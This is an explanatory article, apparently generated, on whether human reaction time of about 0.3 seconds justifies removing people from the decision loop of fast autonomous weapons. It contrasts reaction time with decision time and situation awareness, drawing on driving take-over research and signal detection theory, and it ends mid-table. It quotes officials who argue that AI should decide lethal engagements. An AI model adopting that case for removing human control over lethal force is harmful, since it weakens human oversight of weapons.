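# Human reaction time and the human role in high-speed targeting

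## What is the claim about 0.3 seconds, and what does "in the loop" mean?

Some weapons can detect, track and fire at a target with little or no human help. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down aircraft, missiles and artillery shells, and cheap drones and better AI now bring the same abilities to many other kinds of weapon. This has led to a long debate about human control, which covers both the ethical and legal question of which decisions to kill must be made by a person and the practical question of whether a person can make them when an attack unfolds in seconds.

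A person waiting for a signal, such as a light, takes roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to press a button when it appears. This figure comes up often in the practical debate, and some writers on defence treat it as proof that people are too slow to control fast weapons and must therefore leave "the loop", the cycle of steps from noticing a target to firing at it.

### The argument and its users

Lewis states the claim very clearly in *Flash War*, an undated essay on a personal website that imagines an accidental war between American and Chinese drones. Lewis puts human visual reaction time at "approximately 250 milliseconds" and compares it with computer vision systems that supposedly identify a threat, calculate its path and authorise an intercept in less than one millisecond. Lewis concludes that the operator is fit for obsolescence, and that a drone swarm whose owner insists on human approval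 for every shot will lose to one whose owner does not.

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A person needs 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to respond to a signal.
2. Machines, and the threats they face, act faster than that.
3. A weapon that waits for a person will therefore fire too late.
4. So the person must leave the loop.

The figure also appears in a May 2026 commentary, *The Dilemma of Autonomous Weapons* (Shanahan, 2026), which includes a summary of a short paper by the engineer Terigi Ciccone. According to the summary, hypersonic missiles, lasers and drone swarms make human reaction times of 200 to 300 milliseconds "irrelevant". Microsoft's Copilot wrote the summary, so the wording may not be Ciccone's. A personal essay and a chatbot's summary are weak sources, and they show only that the figure is in circulation, not that anyone in command relies on it.

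Robert Marks, a specialist in swarm intelligence (the coordinated behaviour of many simple agents), made the same argument earlier without the exact number. *Marks*, a May 2021 Mind Matters article, quotes him as saying that drones in two battling swarms need reaction times "in the milliseconds" and that humans cannot react quickly enough for one drone, let alone hundreds. He compares the swarms to gunfighters in the Old West, where the second-fastest draw usually dies. The article also cites a general in support of his view.

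### What General Murray said

The general was John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which runs the US Army's modernisation. He spoke on 22 April 2021 at an event that his command hosted with the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, according to Inside Defense. He asked his audience to imagine a swarm of a hundred drones, some armed, some jamming and some only watching, and asked whether a human could choose which to engage first and then make a hundred separate decisions. Asia Times quotes him as adding that once the swarm is "three kilometers out", nobody will have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard.

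Murray cited no human reaction time in the accounts of that talk. His 30 seconds is about a hundred times longer than a reaction. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021), he was referring to the way commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had approved strikes, by gathering round a map with their intelligence, operations and fire-support officers and a military lawyer to talk it through.

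Murray's argument is about workload, and it would hold even if human reactions were twice as fast. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in about 108 seconds. If one person has to approve a hundred shots in that time, each gets about one second. That is three or four times a normal reaction time, so the operator could easily press a button for every shot before the swarm arrived, but would not have time to examine every target.

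Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had reasoned the same way three years earlier. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) quotes him as saying that human-directed weapons can handle "one or two or a few drones" if people see them coming, but he doubted they could handle larger numbers. Murray had been milder at a webinar in January 2021, where he called human control against swarms of small drones "not impossible, but harder", according to The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible*.

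He doubted the need for human approval when the target is an unmanned machine. But for a lethal effect against another human, he told the April audience, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". People who quote him tend to omit this limit.

In April, Murray also made a point about accuracy that people easily confuse with the one about speed. He recalled that the Army used to pass young tank gunners who correctly identified 80 percent of the friendly and enemy vehicles on flash cards, whereas experimental algorithms now reached about 98.8 percent. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) uses the comparison to question why anyone would prefer a person who is right four times out of five. But the two numbers do not come from the same test, since 80 percent was a pass mark for beginners and 98.8 percent was a result from experimental software.

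Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, has made the accuracy argument more bluntly. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he said in July 2026 that the choice should go to AI once it is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", though he added that one had to be confident that it was. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement instead, and opens with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds has no bearing on this disagreement.

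### The step from reacting to judging

Step 3 of the argument follows from the first two only if all the person has to do is respond. But a person who controls a weapon also has to identify the target and decide whether to shoot it.

When the brake lights of the car ahead come on, a driver who is watching them brakes. The delay before the driver's foot starts to move is a *reaction time*, the interval between a signal and the start of a response by a person who is waiting for that signal.

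When the same driver wants to overtake a slow lorry on a two-lane road, they have to notice the oncoming car, estimate its speed and distance, and decide whether the gap is large enough. The military counterpart is *decision time*, the time a person needs to perceive a target, understand the situation and choose whether to fire.

The oncoming car, meanwhile, sets a deadline. If the two cars will meet in 12 seconds and overtaking takes 8, the driver has 4 seconds to decide, however fast they can press the pedal. In an engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target, from selecting the target to the effect on it), the equivalent is the *time available*, which is the time left for a human decision after subtracting the time for detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight.

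A person can control the shot if they can decide in the time available. Reaction time is a small part of the time needed to decide. If a missile is 40 seconds away, a computer that classifies it in one millisecond does not shorten the deadline, and it may leave the operator more of those 40 seconds to decide.

Judging takes longer than reacting, so in a very fast engagement the operator is worse off than the 0.3-second figure implies. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. It reports that people need at least roughly three seconds to build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and that this awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* claims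 that without at least a minute's thought, people overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. The two estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, presumably because they describe different tasks, but both are at least ten times the reaction time.

The comparison with overtaking is also imperfect, because a driver who runs out of time can stay behind the lorry and lose only a few minutes, while a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no such safe default. The argument is therefore much stronger for defence against incoming weapons than for an attack whose timing the attacker chooses.

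Step 4 also has a gap, because even where nobody can approve a shot in the final second, somebody may have judged the matter earlier. The Small Wars Journal article, by a retired general and the head of a defence technology company, describes a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour inside set boundaries. This is *pre-authorisation*, which means permission to fire given in advance for a defined kind of target, place and period. The commander can spend hours on the decision but cannot look at the particular vehicle that the weapon later hits. Whether that limitation matters depends a great deal on who else is on the road.

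### The version about tempo

Military writers often make the case by describing a race, without mentioning the 0.3 seconds. They usually refer to the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, in which a fighter takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses a response, carries it out and begins again. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed.

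This leads some to argue that people slow the cycle down. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a human sits at the "decide" step. The author limits the claim to certain decisions in certain settings and finds it easier to defend for cyber operations than for lethal ones. Kendall, as Secretary, spoke more categorically. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in remarks reported in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. An expert on a US programme that simulates robot swarms gave a similar warning in Smithsonian Magazine, saying that the human controllers constantly wanted to interrupt the machines and that slowing the AI to human speed meant losing.

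This argument is better than the one about reaction time because it concerns the whole decision, but it still assumes that the faster side wins. Close-range air combat should be a favourable case for that assumption, yet a test flight in May 2024 only partly supported it. An AI-flown F-16 fought mock engagements against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall, who sat in the AI's aircraft, told a conference that it was "roughly an even fight", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He expected the AI to beat a less experienced pilot, and the 2024 software is now old. But the computer already reacted far faster than any pilot, so reaction speed alone did not decide the outcome.

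It is unclear who first introduced the 0.3-second figure to defence writing. The tempo argument goes back at least to 2017, when the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain described "hyperwar", conflict with almost no human decision-making in the OODA loop. Their definition, which American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes, includes the phrase "near-instantaneous responses" but no number.

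It is also unclear whether any official rule is based on the 0.3-second figure. The main US policy document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its statement of policy does not specify a number of seconds.

### In, on and out of the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the idea of the loop throughout the legal debate on military AI, from the morality of automated killing to the control of secret algorithms. The usual scheme has three positions, which The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes in much the same terms.

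| Position | What the weapon does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Does not fire at a target until a person approves it | Approves or refuses | Artillery that waits for a soldier to approve a computer-generated order |
| Human on the loop | Selects and fires by itself | Watches and can stop it | The Phalanx naval gun in its automatic mode |
| Human out of the loop | Selects and fires by itself | Cannot intervene in time | Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles from rockets within milliseconds |

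A stop button puts a person on the loop only if the person can judge the situation and press it before the weapon fires. If the operator needs five seconds to decide but has only two, the operator is out of the loop, even if the role is officially called "on the loop". Kendall described nearly this situation in the same remarks, saying that people can watch over what the AI is doing but will lose if they try to intervene.

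Usage also varies between authors. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes a user as "in the loop" if they have complete control to start or stop the automation. In the table above, a person who can only stop the weapon is "on the loop".

US policy sorts weapons into two classes. A *semi-autonomous weapon*, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon may still have a person watching it, since the directive uses the term "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The second class therefore covers both lower rows of the table.

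The same weapon can belong to either class, depending on its setting. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), Kendall recalls commanding a Hawk anti-aircraft missile battery in Europe in 1975. His console had an "automatic" setting that would have let the battery shoot down aircraft on its own, but his unit never used it.

Such switches make simple policy statements hard to interpret. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that the military had no authority to put a human out of the loop. He said a person had to authorise the engagement "at some point" in the decision cycle (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). A few months later, Murray pointed out that crews can already set the Patriot air-defence system to engage automatically. Whether the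 two statements conflict depends on whether turning the switch counts as authorising each shot that follows.

### The steps of an engagement

US forces divide an attack into six steps. They *find* a possible target, *fix* its position and identity, *track* it as it moves, *target* it by choosing a weapon and deciding whether to use it, *engage* it by firing, and *assess* the result. Most of the human judgement happens during fixing and targeting. The quarter of a second in the reaction-time argument covers only the time between reaching a decision and pressing a button.

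Machines can save far more time than that elsewhere in the sequence. In the Army's Project Convergence exercises of autumn 2020, AI picked out possible targets in satellite images and passed the data to artillery batteries in "tens of seconds", Murray said, compared with "tens of minutes" for the traditional process. A person still approved each order before it reached the guns.

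## What does a reaction time of 0.3 seconds measure?

The figure of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds comes from one of the simplest tests in psychology, in which a person presses a button as soon as a shape appears on a screen. The person knows that the shape is coming and roughly when, and has only one response to make. Psychologists call the delay before the press a *simple reaction time*.

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, gave a calibrated version of this test to 1,469 volunteers aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. The shape was a large black-and-white bull's-eye, which appeared to the left or right of a central cross, 1 to 1.8 seconds after the previous one. Each volunteer did 20 practice trials and then 120 scored trials. The test took about four minutes in a quiet room.

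The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds. Individual averages had a standard deviation of 27 milliseconds, so most fell between about 200 and 260. Reactions slowed by 0.55 milliseconds for each year of age, or only about 22 milliseconds between the ages of 20 and 60. Sex and education made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 189 people in California, gave an average of 238 milliseconds.

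Part of each measurement came from the equipment. The screen took 11 milliseconds to show the bull's-eye and the mouse took 6.8 to register the press. Subtracting both brings the average down to 213 milliseconds. Computer delays can reach 100 milliseconds in other laboratories, which may help explain why the averages in the large studies that Woods and colleagues list range from 233 to almost 400. The biggest of those studies, with a military sample of 107,413 people, averaged 261 milliseconds. A range of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds is therefore a fair summary for this kind of test. For a weapon operator, it would make more sense to include the equipment delay, because a slow console also delays the response.

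Francis Galton recorded reaction times of 181 to 189 milliseconds in the late nineteenth century, but he may have kept only the fastest of three attempts by each person, which would make his subjects look quicker than they typically were. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) argue in *The Victorians were still faster than us* that Galton's subjects were quicker than people today. The dispute is about hundredths of a second, which is too little to affect the argument about weapons.

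A separate finger-tapping test measured how long each volunteer needed just to press the button, which accounted for about 100 of the 231 milliseconds. The remaining 131 went to detecting the bull's-eye. Neither part includes a choice, because the volunteer has already decided to press before the bull's-eye appears.

This readiness leads some people to press too early. These false alarms made up 3.2 percent of all responses in the New Zealand test. A false alarm in a laboratory spoils one trial, but on a weapon console it could mean firing at nothing or at the wrong target.

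### Adding a choice

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared simple reactions with *choice reactions*, in which each of several possible signals requires its own response. He reasoned that the extra time a choice reaction takes is the time needed to tell the signals apart and select a response. He also tested an intermediate task, in which the person responds to one signal and ignores the others, which is closer to the choice between firing and holding fire. His subtraction works only if adding a choice leaves the other stages of the reaction unchanged, which later psychologists have often doubted, but it gives a useful rough estimate.

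Almost all the New Zealand volunteers also took a choice test on the same day. In this test, described in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), volunteers pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The average response took 550 milliseconds, so even this easy choice more than doubled the reaction time. Subtracting the simple reaction time leaves 319 milliseconds for telling the letters apart and choosing a button. The large military sample averaged 592 milliseconds on a separate choice test.

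It also introduces mistakes. The volunteers pressed the wrong button 6.5 percent of the time.

When the target was a blue P, people took longer to reject letters that shared its colour or shape. They took 527 milliseconds to reject an orange F, 577 to reject a blue F and 573 to reject an orange P.

The test shortened the interval between letters after two correct answers in a row and lengthened it after each miss. The shortest interval people reached averaged 0.83 seconds, which is close to the one second per drone that an operator would have against the hundred-drone swarm in General Murray's example. So people can make about one two-way choice per second for a few minutes, getting roughly one in fifteen wrong, if there are only four possible objects and all are clearly visible.

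### The Hick-Hyman law

More options generally mean slower responses. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel had people rest their ten fingers on ten keys and raise the one that matched a numeral, with Arabic numerals for one hand and Roman numerals for the other. William Hick and Ray Hyman later studied how response time grows with the number of choices, as *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts. They found that it grows with the logarithm of that number. A common form of the Hick-Hyman law, for *n* equally likely choices, is:

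RT = a + b log₂(n)

Here *a* is the time for the parts of the response that do not depend on the number of choices, such as seeing the signal and moving the finger, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the choices. Suppose *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds per doubling (or per "bit" of information). Eight choices are three doublings of one, so the response takes 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65 seconds. With sixteen choices, it would take 0.8 seconds.

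Psychologists disagree about why Hick's law holds. Hick treated the person as a communication channel with limited capacity. According to *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, Donald Laming objected that the mathematics of such channels depends on encoding many signals together, which is impossible when they arrive one at a time.

Practice also reduces the delay caused by having more choices. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that some researchers found no difference between few and many choices in well-trained people. A crowded control panel may therefore slow an experienced operator only a little.

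The number of buttons rarely makes a target difficult. Firing and holding fire are only two options, for which the illustrative constants give 0.35 seconds. The letter test also had two buttons but took 0.55 seconds, probably in part because people had to combine colour and shape before answering. A blurred or ambiguous target would take longer still, and the law's formula has no term for that difficulty.

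### Trading accuracy for speed

The drift-diffusion model does have such a term. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, describe a two-way choice as a noisy running total of evidence. The total starts between two thresholds, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches either of them. Over a very short time *dt*, the total *x* changes by:

dx = v dt + s dW

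The *drift rate*, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, and it is higher when the stimulus is clearer. The second term is random noise of size *s*, which explains why the same person can answer the same question quickly on one occasion and slowly, or wrongly, on another. The full response time also includes the time it takes to see the stimulus and move the finger.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the total moves one step at a time, and each step has probability *p* of going towards the right answer. If both thresholds are *k* steps from the start, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ). The table applies this formula, and the matching one for the average number of steps, to three settings from Ratcliff and McKoon's simulations.

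| Steps towards the right answer | Distance to each threshold | Average steps before a response | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 48 | 2% |
| 55% | 10 | 76 | 12% |
| 55% | 6 | 32 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold from ten steps to six more than halves the time but almost doubles the errors. Better evidence makes the person both faster and more accurate. A clearer sensor picture could therefore speed up an operator without the added errors that an instruction to hurry would cause.

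How much accuracy people lose by hurrying depends on the task, and the loss can be small. Ratcliff and McKoon asked 14 students to watch a cluster of dots and say whether it was drifting left or right, while some of the dots jumped about at random. Asking for speed instead of accuracy cut the median response time by 120 to 200 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points. Moving only the thresholds in the model could account for both changes. This is mildly encouraging for tasks that need quick decisions, though the students had nothing at stake and the dots contained all the information they needed.

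Expectations also affect reaction time. In another experiment, 17 students knew that three quarters of the displays in a block would drift in one direction. They became faster and more accurate for that direction, and slower and less accurate for the other. In the model, they started closer to the threshold for the answer they expected. An operator who expects an attack may similarly need less evidence to conclude that one has begun.

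Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for decisions that people make in a single stage, with average times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Checking an aircraft's identity against its course, its radio replies and the day's orders involves several stages. The trade-off probably still applies to such a decision, but the dot experiments are not a sound basis for estimating how many seconds it takes.

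### Slow responses and lapses

Response times that average 0.25 seconds have a lower limit, but some can be much longer than the average, so their distribution has a long tail on the slow side. When Ratcliff and McKoon made the dots harder to read, the fast end of the distribution moved by less than 40 milliseconds, while the slow end moved by up to 300.

An average hides this tail of slow responses. Suppose an operator responds to 97 signals in 0.25 seconds each and to three signals in 2 seconds each. The average is about 0.30 seconds, although no single response took that time. If the weapon needed an answer within a second, the operator would respond too late to three of the 100 signals, even though the average is well under the limit.

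Leaving out slow responses can make the tail look shorter. Woods and colleagues counted any response slower than one second as a miss and left it out of the average. Their volunteers gave no valid response to about 3 percent of the signals. Many of these misses may have come from pressing too soon, since volunteers who missed more signals also gave more false alarms.

Lack of sleep makes very slow reactions much more common. Researchers usually measure this with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a running timer appears, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. They generally count a response slower than 500 milliseconds as a *lapse*. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, going without sleep raised the median reaction time from 243 to 301 milliseconds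 and the average number of lapses from 0.56 to 7.67.

The tired participants' median reaction time stayed close to the usual 0.3 seconds, which alone would suggest they were still fit for the job. Their lapses are more worrying, and some last far longer than half a second. A better display or a faster button cannot shorten a lapse of more than three seconds, which *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* treats as a brief episode of sleep because the person's eyes are 95 percent likely to be closed.

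Missing part of a night's sleep has a milder effect. In *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, the average reaction time rose from 336 to 375 milliseconds and lapses became more common.

The effect of tiredness on the time people take over harder choices is less clear. The participants who had no sleep took no longer than usual to choose between gambles, even though their reactions had slowed. But people can maintain their speed at the expense of accuracy. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* found a lower drift rate in a two-choice task after sleep loss, which suggests that people were extracting evidence more slowly or less well. Three hours of sleep did not restore the drift rate.

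Even a rested person responds more slowly and lapses more often the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the New Zealand test, the average reaction time rose from 228 milliseconds in the first 20 trials to 237 in the last 20. That increase is tiny, but it appeared within four minutes, and a watch at a radar console lasts for hours.

These tests also keep people busy. Lim and Dinges, in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*, describe the psychomotor vigilance test as having a "high signal-load", meaning that signals come often. An air-defence crew may see no real threat for months. A test with a signal every few seconds probably overstates how alert people would be after a long, uneventful watch.

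### The parts of a firing decision outside the test

A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is about the shortest time in which a rested, warned person can detect an expected signal and make a response they have already prepared. They can act sooner only by guessing when the signal will come instead of responding to it.

The experimenters also told the volunteers in advance what the signal would look like, that every signal was genuine and which button to press, so the volunteers had little left to decide. An operator has to work out the equivalent facts during the engagement. They must notice one contact among many, identify it and judge what it is about to do. They must also consider whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk, whether their orders allow them to fire, and whether they can safely wait for better information.

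A lower bound on response time can still settle some cases. If an engagement leaves a person less than about 0.2 seconds to respond, they cannot approve or stop the shot, however well trained they are. If it leaves five or thirty seconds, whether they can do so depends on how long the judgement takes.

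## How long do people need to judge a target, alone or with a machine's advice?

An operator who turns to a screen full of contacts after an alarm has to work out what is there before deciding whether to shoot. Psychologists call the result *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. Building it probably takes most of the decision time in a fast engagement.

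Much of the research on how long people need to take over from a machine comes from studies of automated cars. These cars sometimes meet a situation they cannot handle and hand control back to a person who has been reading or resting. That person is in much the same position as an operator who must suddenly make a decision about a weapon that has been running by itself.

### Rebuilding the scene

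Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 drivers animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat and with working mirrors. Each driver watched 24 clips, which lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. When the screen went black, the driver had unlimited time to rebuild the final scene by placing cars on a plan of the road and marking each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. Two groups saw clips that started at different moments but ended at the same one, so the researchers could compare short and long views of the same scene.

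Some details took much longer to learn than others. Drivers put cars in roughly the right part of the road's width after 3 seconds, and more viewing brought no significant improvement. The number of cars they remembered stopped rising at about 7 seconds, and the accuracy of the cars' positions stopped improving at about 12. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip.

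Speed came last partly because a driver has to find a car before following its movement. Eye-tracking fits this explanation, since drivers glanced at the mirrors often in the first few seconds and then spent longer looking at the road ahead. The cars' speeds were also very similar. The smallest difference was 1.25 metres per second, which changes the gap between two cars by less than nine metres in seven seconds. An operator would not need 20 seconds to see that a missile is moving faster than an airliner, especially on a radar display that shows speed as a number.

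The drivers' sense of whether they had seen enough was a poor measure of how well they understood the scenes, since those who said they had too little time did not reconstruct them significantly worse than the others. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they felt ready to take control, and they generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. If the same holds at a weapon console, asking operators whether they feel ready will not reveal whether they have understood the situation.

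ARI, the advocacy group whose figures of three and seven seconds appeared earlier, cites this experiment in support of a five-second minimum for decisions to fire. Its seven-second figure fairly reflects the results for the number of cars, but not for their positions or speeds. The experiment also does not show that a person can make a sound decision in seven seconds, because the drivers had nothing to decide. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested perception, the first part of situation awareness, and that the drivers did not have to work out which cars mattered.

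The driving simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* came closer to testing anticipation. Some drivers drove the whole way, while others took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might emerge. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds before they could detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had driven all along.

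A figure of about seven seconds has since become a common summary of this research. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) give it as the time visually distracted drivers need to regain situation awareness. Nobody knew whether a hazard would affect that awareness, so they showed 32 people clips with and without an impending crash.

### Acting before the picture is complete

Drivers usually act well before seven seconds have passed. In one simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers looked up from another task about 0.5 seconds after an alert, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds. The time they took to look up is close to a simple reaction time, but a driver who has only just looked up knows almost nothing about the traffic.

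Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. They defined take-over time as the time from an alert, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and five used a real car. The experiments yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition.

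The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, about ten times a simple reaction time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed so much. One group, which only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and saw no reason to hurry.

Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, such as when a collision was less than about eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little danger. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of each change better than comparing separate experiments.

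| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Being able to anticipate the alert* | 0.54 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

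*Based on five or fewer studies.

Several of these effects probably apply to a weapon console. An operator who has rehearsed the handover, hears an alarm and has both hands free should respond sooner than one who is surprised by a silent light. Good design and practice might save a second or two, which matters far more in a ten-second engagement than in a two-minute one.

People take longer when they have more time, so the 2.72 seconds in the top row should not be treated as the time a decision requires. An earlier review of 25 studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds available. Some of the extra time may have gone into better decisions and some into finishing another task, such as reading, but take-over times alone can't separate the two.

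Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. Another experiment that Lu and colleagues discuss gave drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds' warning of a hazard. Few drivers with 2 seconds negotiated it safely, while those with 5 or 8 did considerably better. In a separate experiment, drivers with 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle braked and steered more abruptly than those with 7. Other simulator research suggests that drivers may take 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

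As with simple reactions, the averages hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), who also worked on the meta-analysis, emphasise in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual take-over times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. Take-over times generally varied more in conditions with a longer average.

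### From cars to weapons

Driving research separates the time people need to act from the time they need to understand a scene. People can put their hands on the controls in about 1.5 seconds and intervene in 2 to 4, but their understanding of a moderately busy scene keeps improving for at least 7. The exact times are probably different for weapons, but understanding probably still takes longer than acting, because people have to look at objects one after another.

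The driving numbers are too pessimistic for air defence in some respects. The drivers in these experiments were mostly doing something else, whereas an air-defence operator on watch should already know which contacts are on the screen and may need to assess only the new one. The operator's display can also label tracks, calculate speeds and hide irrelevant traffic. Training seems to help too, since people who drove more often placed the cars more accurately in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

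Other features of driving make the numbers too optimistic for targeting. A driver can recognise a lorry on sight, but a radar operator sees only a symbol that might stand for a fighter or an airliner, and an enemy may try to make one look like the other. Drivers also have years of daily practice in ordinary traffic, while an operator may never have seen a real attack.

Looking longer does not settle every case either. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) recount a situation in Afghanistan described by an American colonel. Taliban fighters are shooting at US soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and families may be inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. They may understand the scene within ten seconds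 and still not know what to do, because each option puts different people at risk.

Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time to become aware of the context and decide. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving last-minute adjustments to the person on the spot. Like pre-authorisation, this can shorten the final decision, as long as the situation turns out roughly as the commander expected.

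### Mistaken shots and missed targets

In a shoot/don't-shoot task, a person sees a series of possible targets and must fire at some and spare others. They can err by firing at something they should have spared or by sparing something they should have fired at. A single error rate doesn't distinguish between these errors, although their consequences differ greatly.

Radiologists make a similar yes-or-no judgement when they look for cancer in an X-ray. In a 1988 experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists found 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones when they saw an image for only a quarter of a second. With unlimited time, they found 98 percent and 74 percent.

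An expert can recognise a familiar pattern at a glance, and sometimes that is enough. But experts missed 30 percent of obvious cancers at a glance, compared with 2 percent when they looked longer, and 70 percent of subtle ones, compared with 26 percent. These percentages cover only images that contained a cancer, so they don't measure false alarms, which for a weapon are mistaken shots.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with radar and similar problems, handles both errors together. Douer and Meyer (2018) apply it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* to a weapon that classifies contacts as targets or non-targets with a person involved. The theory describes each judge, human or machine, by two numbers.

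The first is *sensitivity*, written *d′*, the judge's ability to tell targets from everything else. The judge in effect scores each contact on how much it looks like a target. Targets score higher on average than non-targets, but the two sets of scores overlap, and *d′* is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Douer and Meyer consider values from 0.6 to 3. If the judge calls every contact that scores above the midpoint between the averages a target, a *d′* of 0.6 means getting 62 percent of contacts right and a *d′* of 3 means 93 percent.

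The other number describes where the judge draws the line. Someone who badly wants to avoid missing a missile will fire on weak evidence, and someone worried about airliners will demand more. The best threshold, β, depends on how common targets are and on the stakes:

β = ((1 − P) / P) × V

*P* is the proportion of contacts that are targets. *V* is the cost of a mistaken shot divided by the cost of a missed target, with each cost measured against the correct choice. In Douer and Meyer's main example, one contact in five is a target and *V* is two thirds, so β is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. The person should fire only if the evidence favours "target" by at least 2.7 to 1.

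A *V* of two thirds means that a mistaken shot is treated as less bad than a missed target. That may suit a warship under missile attack, but it is hard to justify near a busy air corridor. If a mistaken shot were ten times as bad as a missed target, β would be 40. Different orders could therefore lead two equally skilled operators to fire very different numbers of mistaken shots.

Time pressure can affect both numbers. A person who looks only briefly gathers less evidence, which lowers their sensitivity. They may also fire on weaker evidence to avoid being late, as in the drift-diffusion model. Instructions partly determine how much evidence they demand, and commanders can decide in advance which error they would rather risk.

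### When to follow the machine

A machine's label changes how much more evidence a person needs. The table applies the formula above, with *V* still at two thirds, to 1,000 contacts. It assumes a machine that correctly labels 90 percent of targets and mislabels 10 percent of non-targets as targets.

| Actual targets among 1,000 contacts | Targets labelled "target" | Other contacts labelled "target" | Evidence the operator needs before firing at a labelled contact |
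|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 3.6 to 1 |

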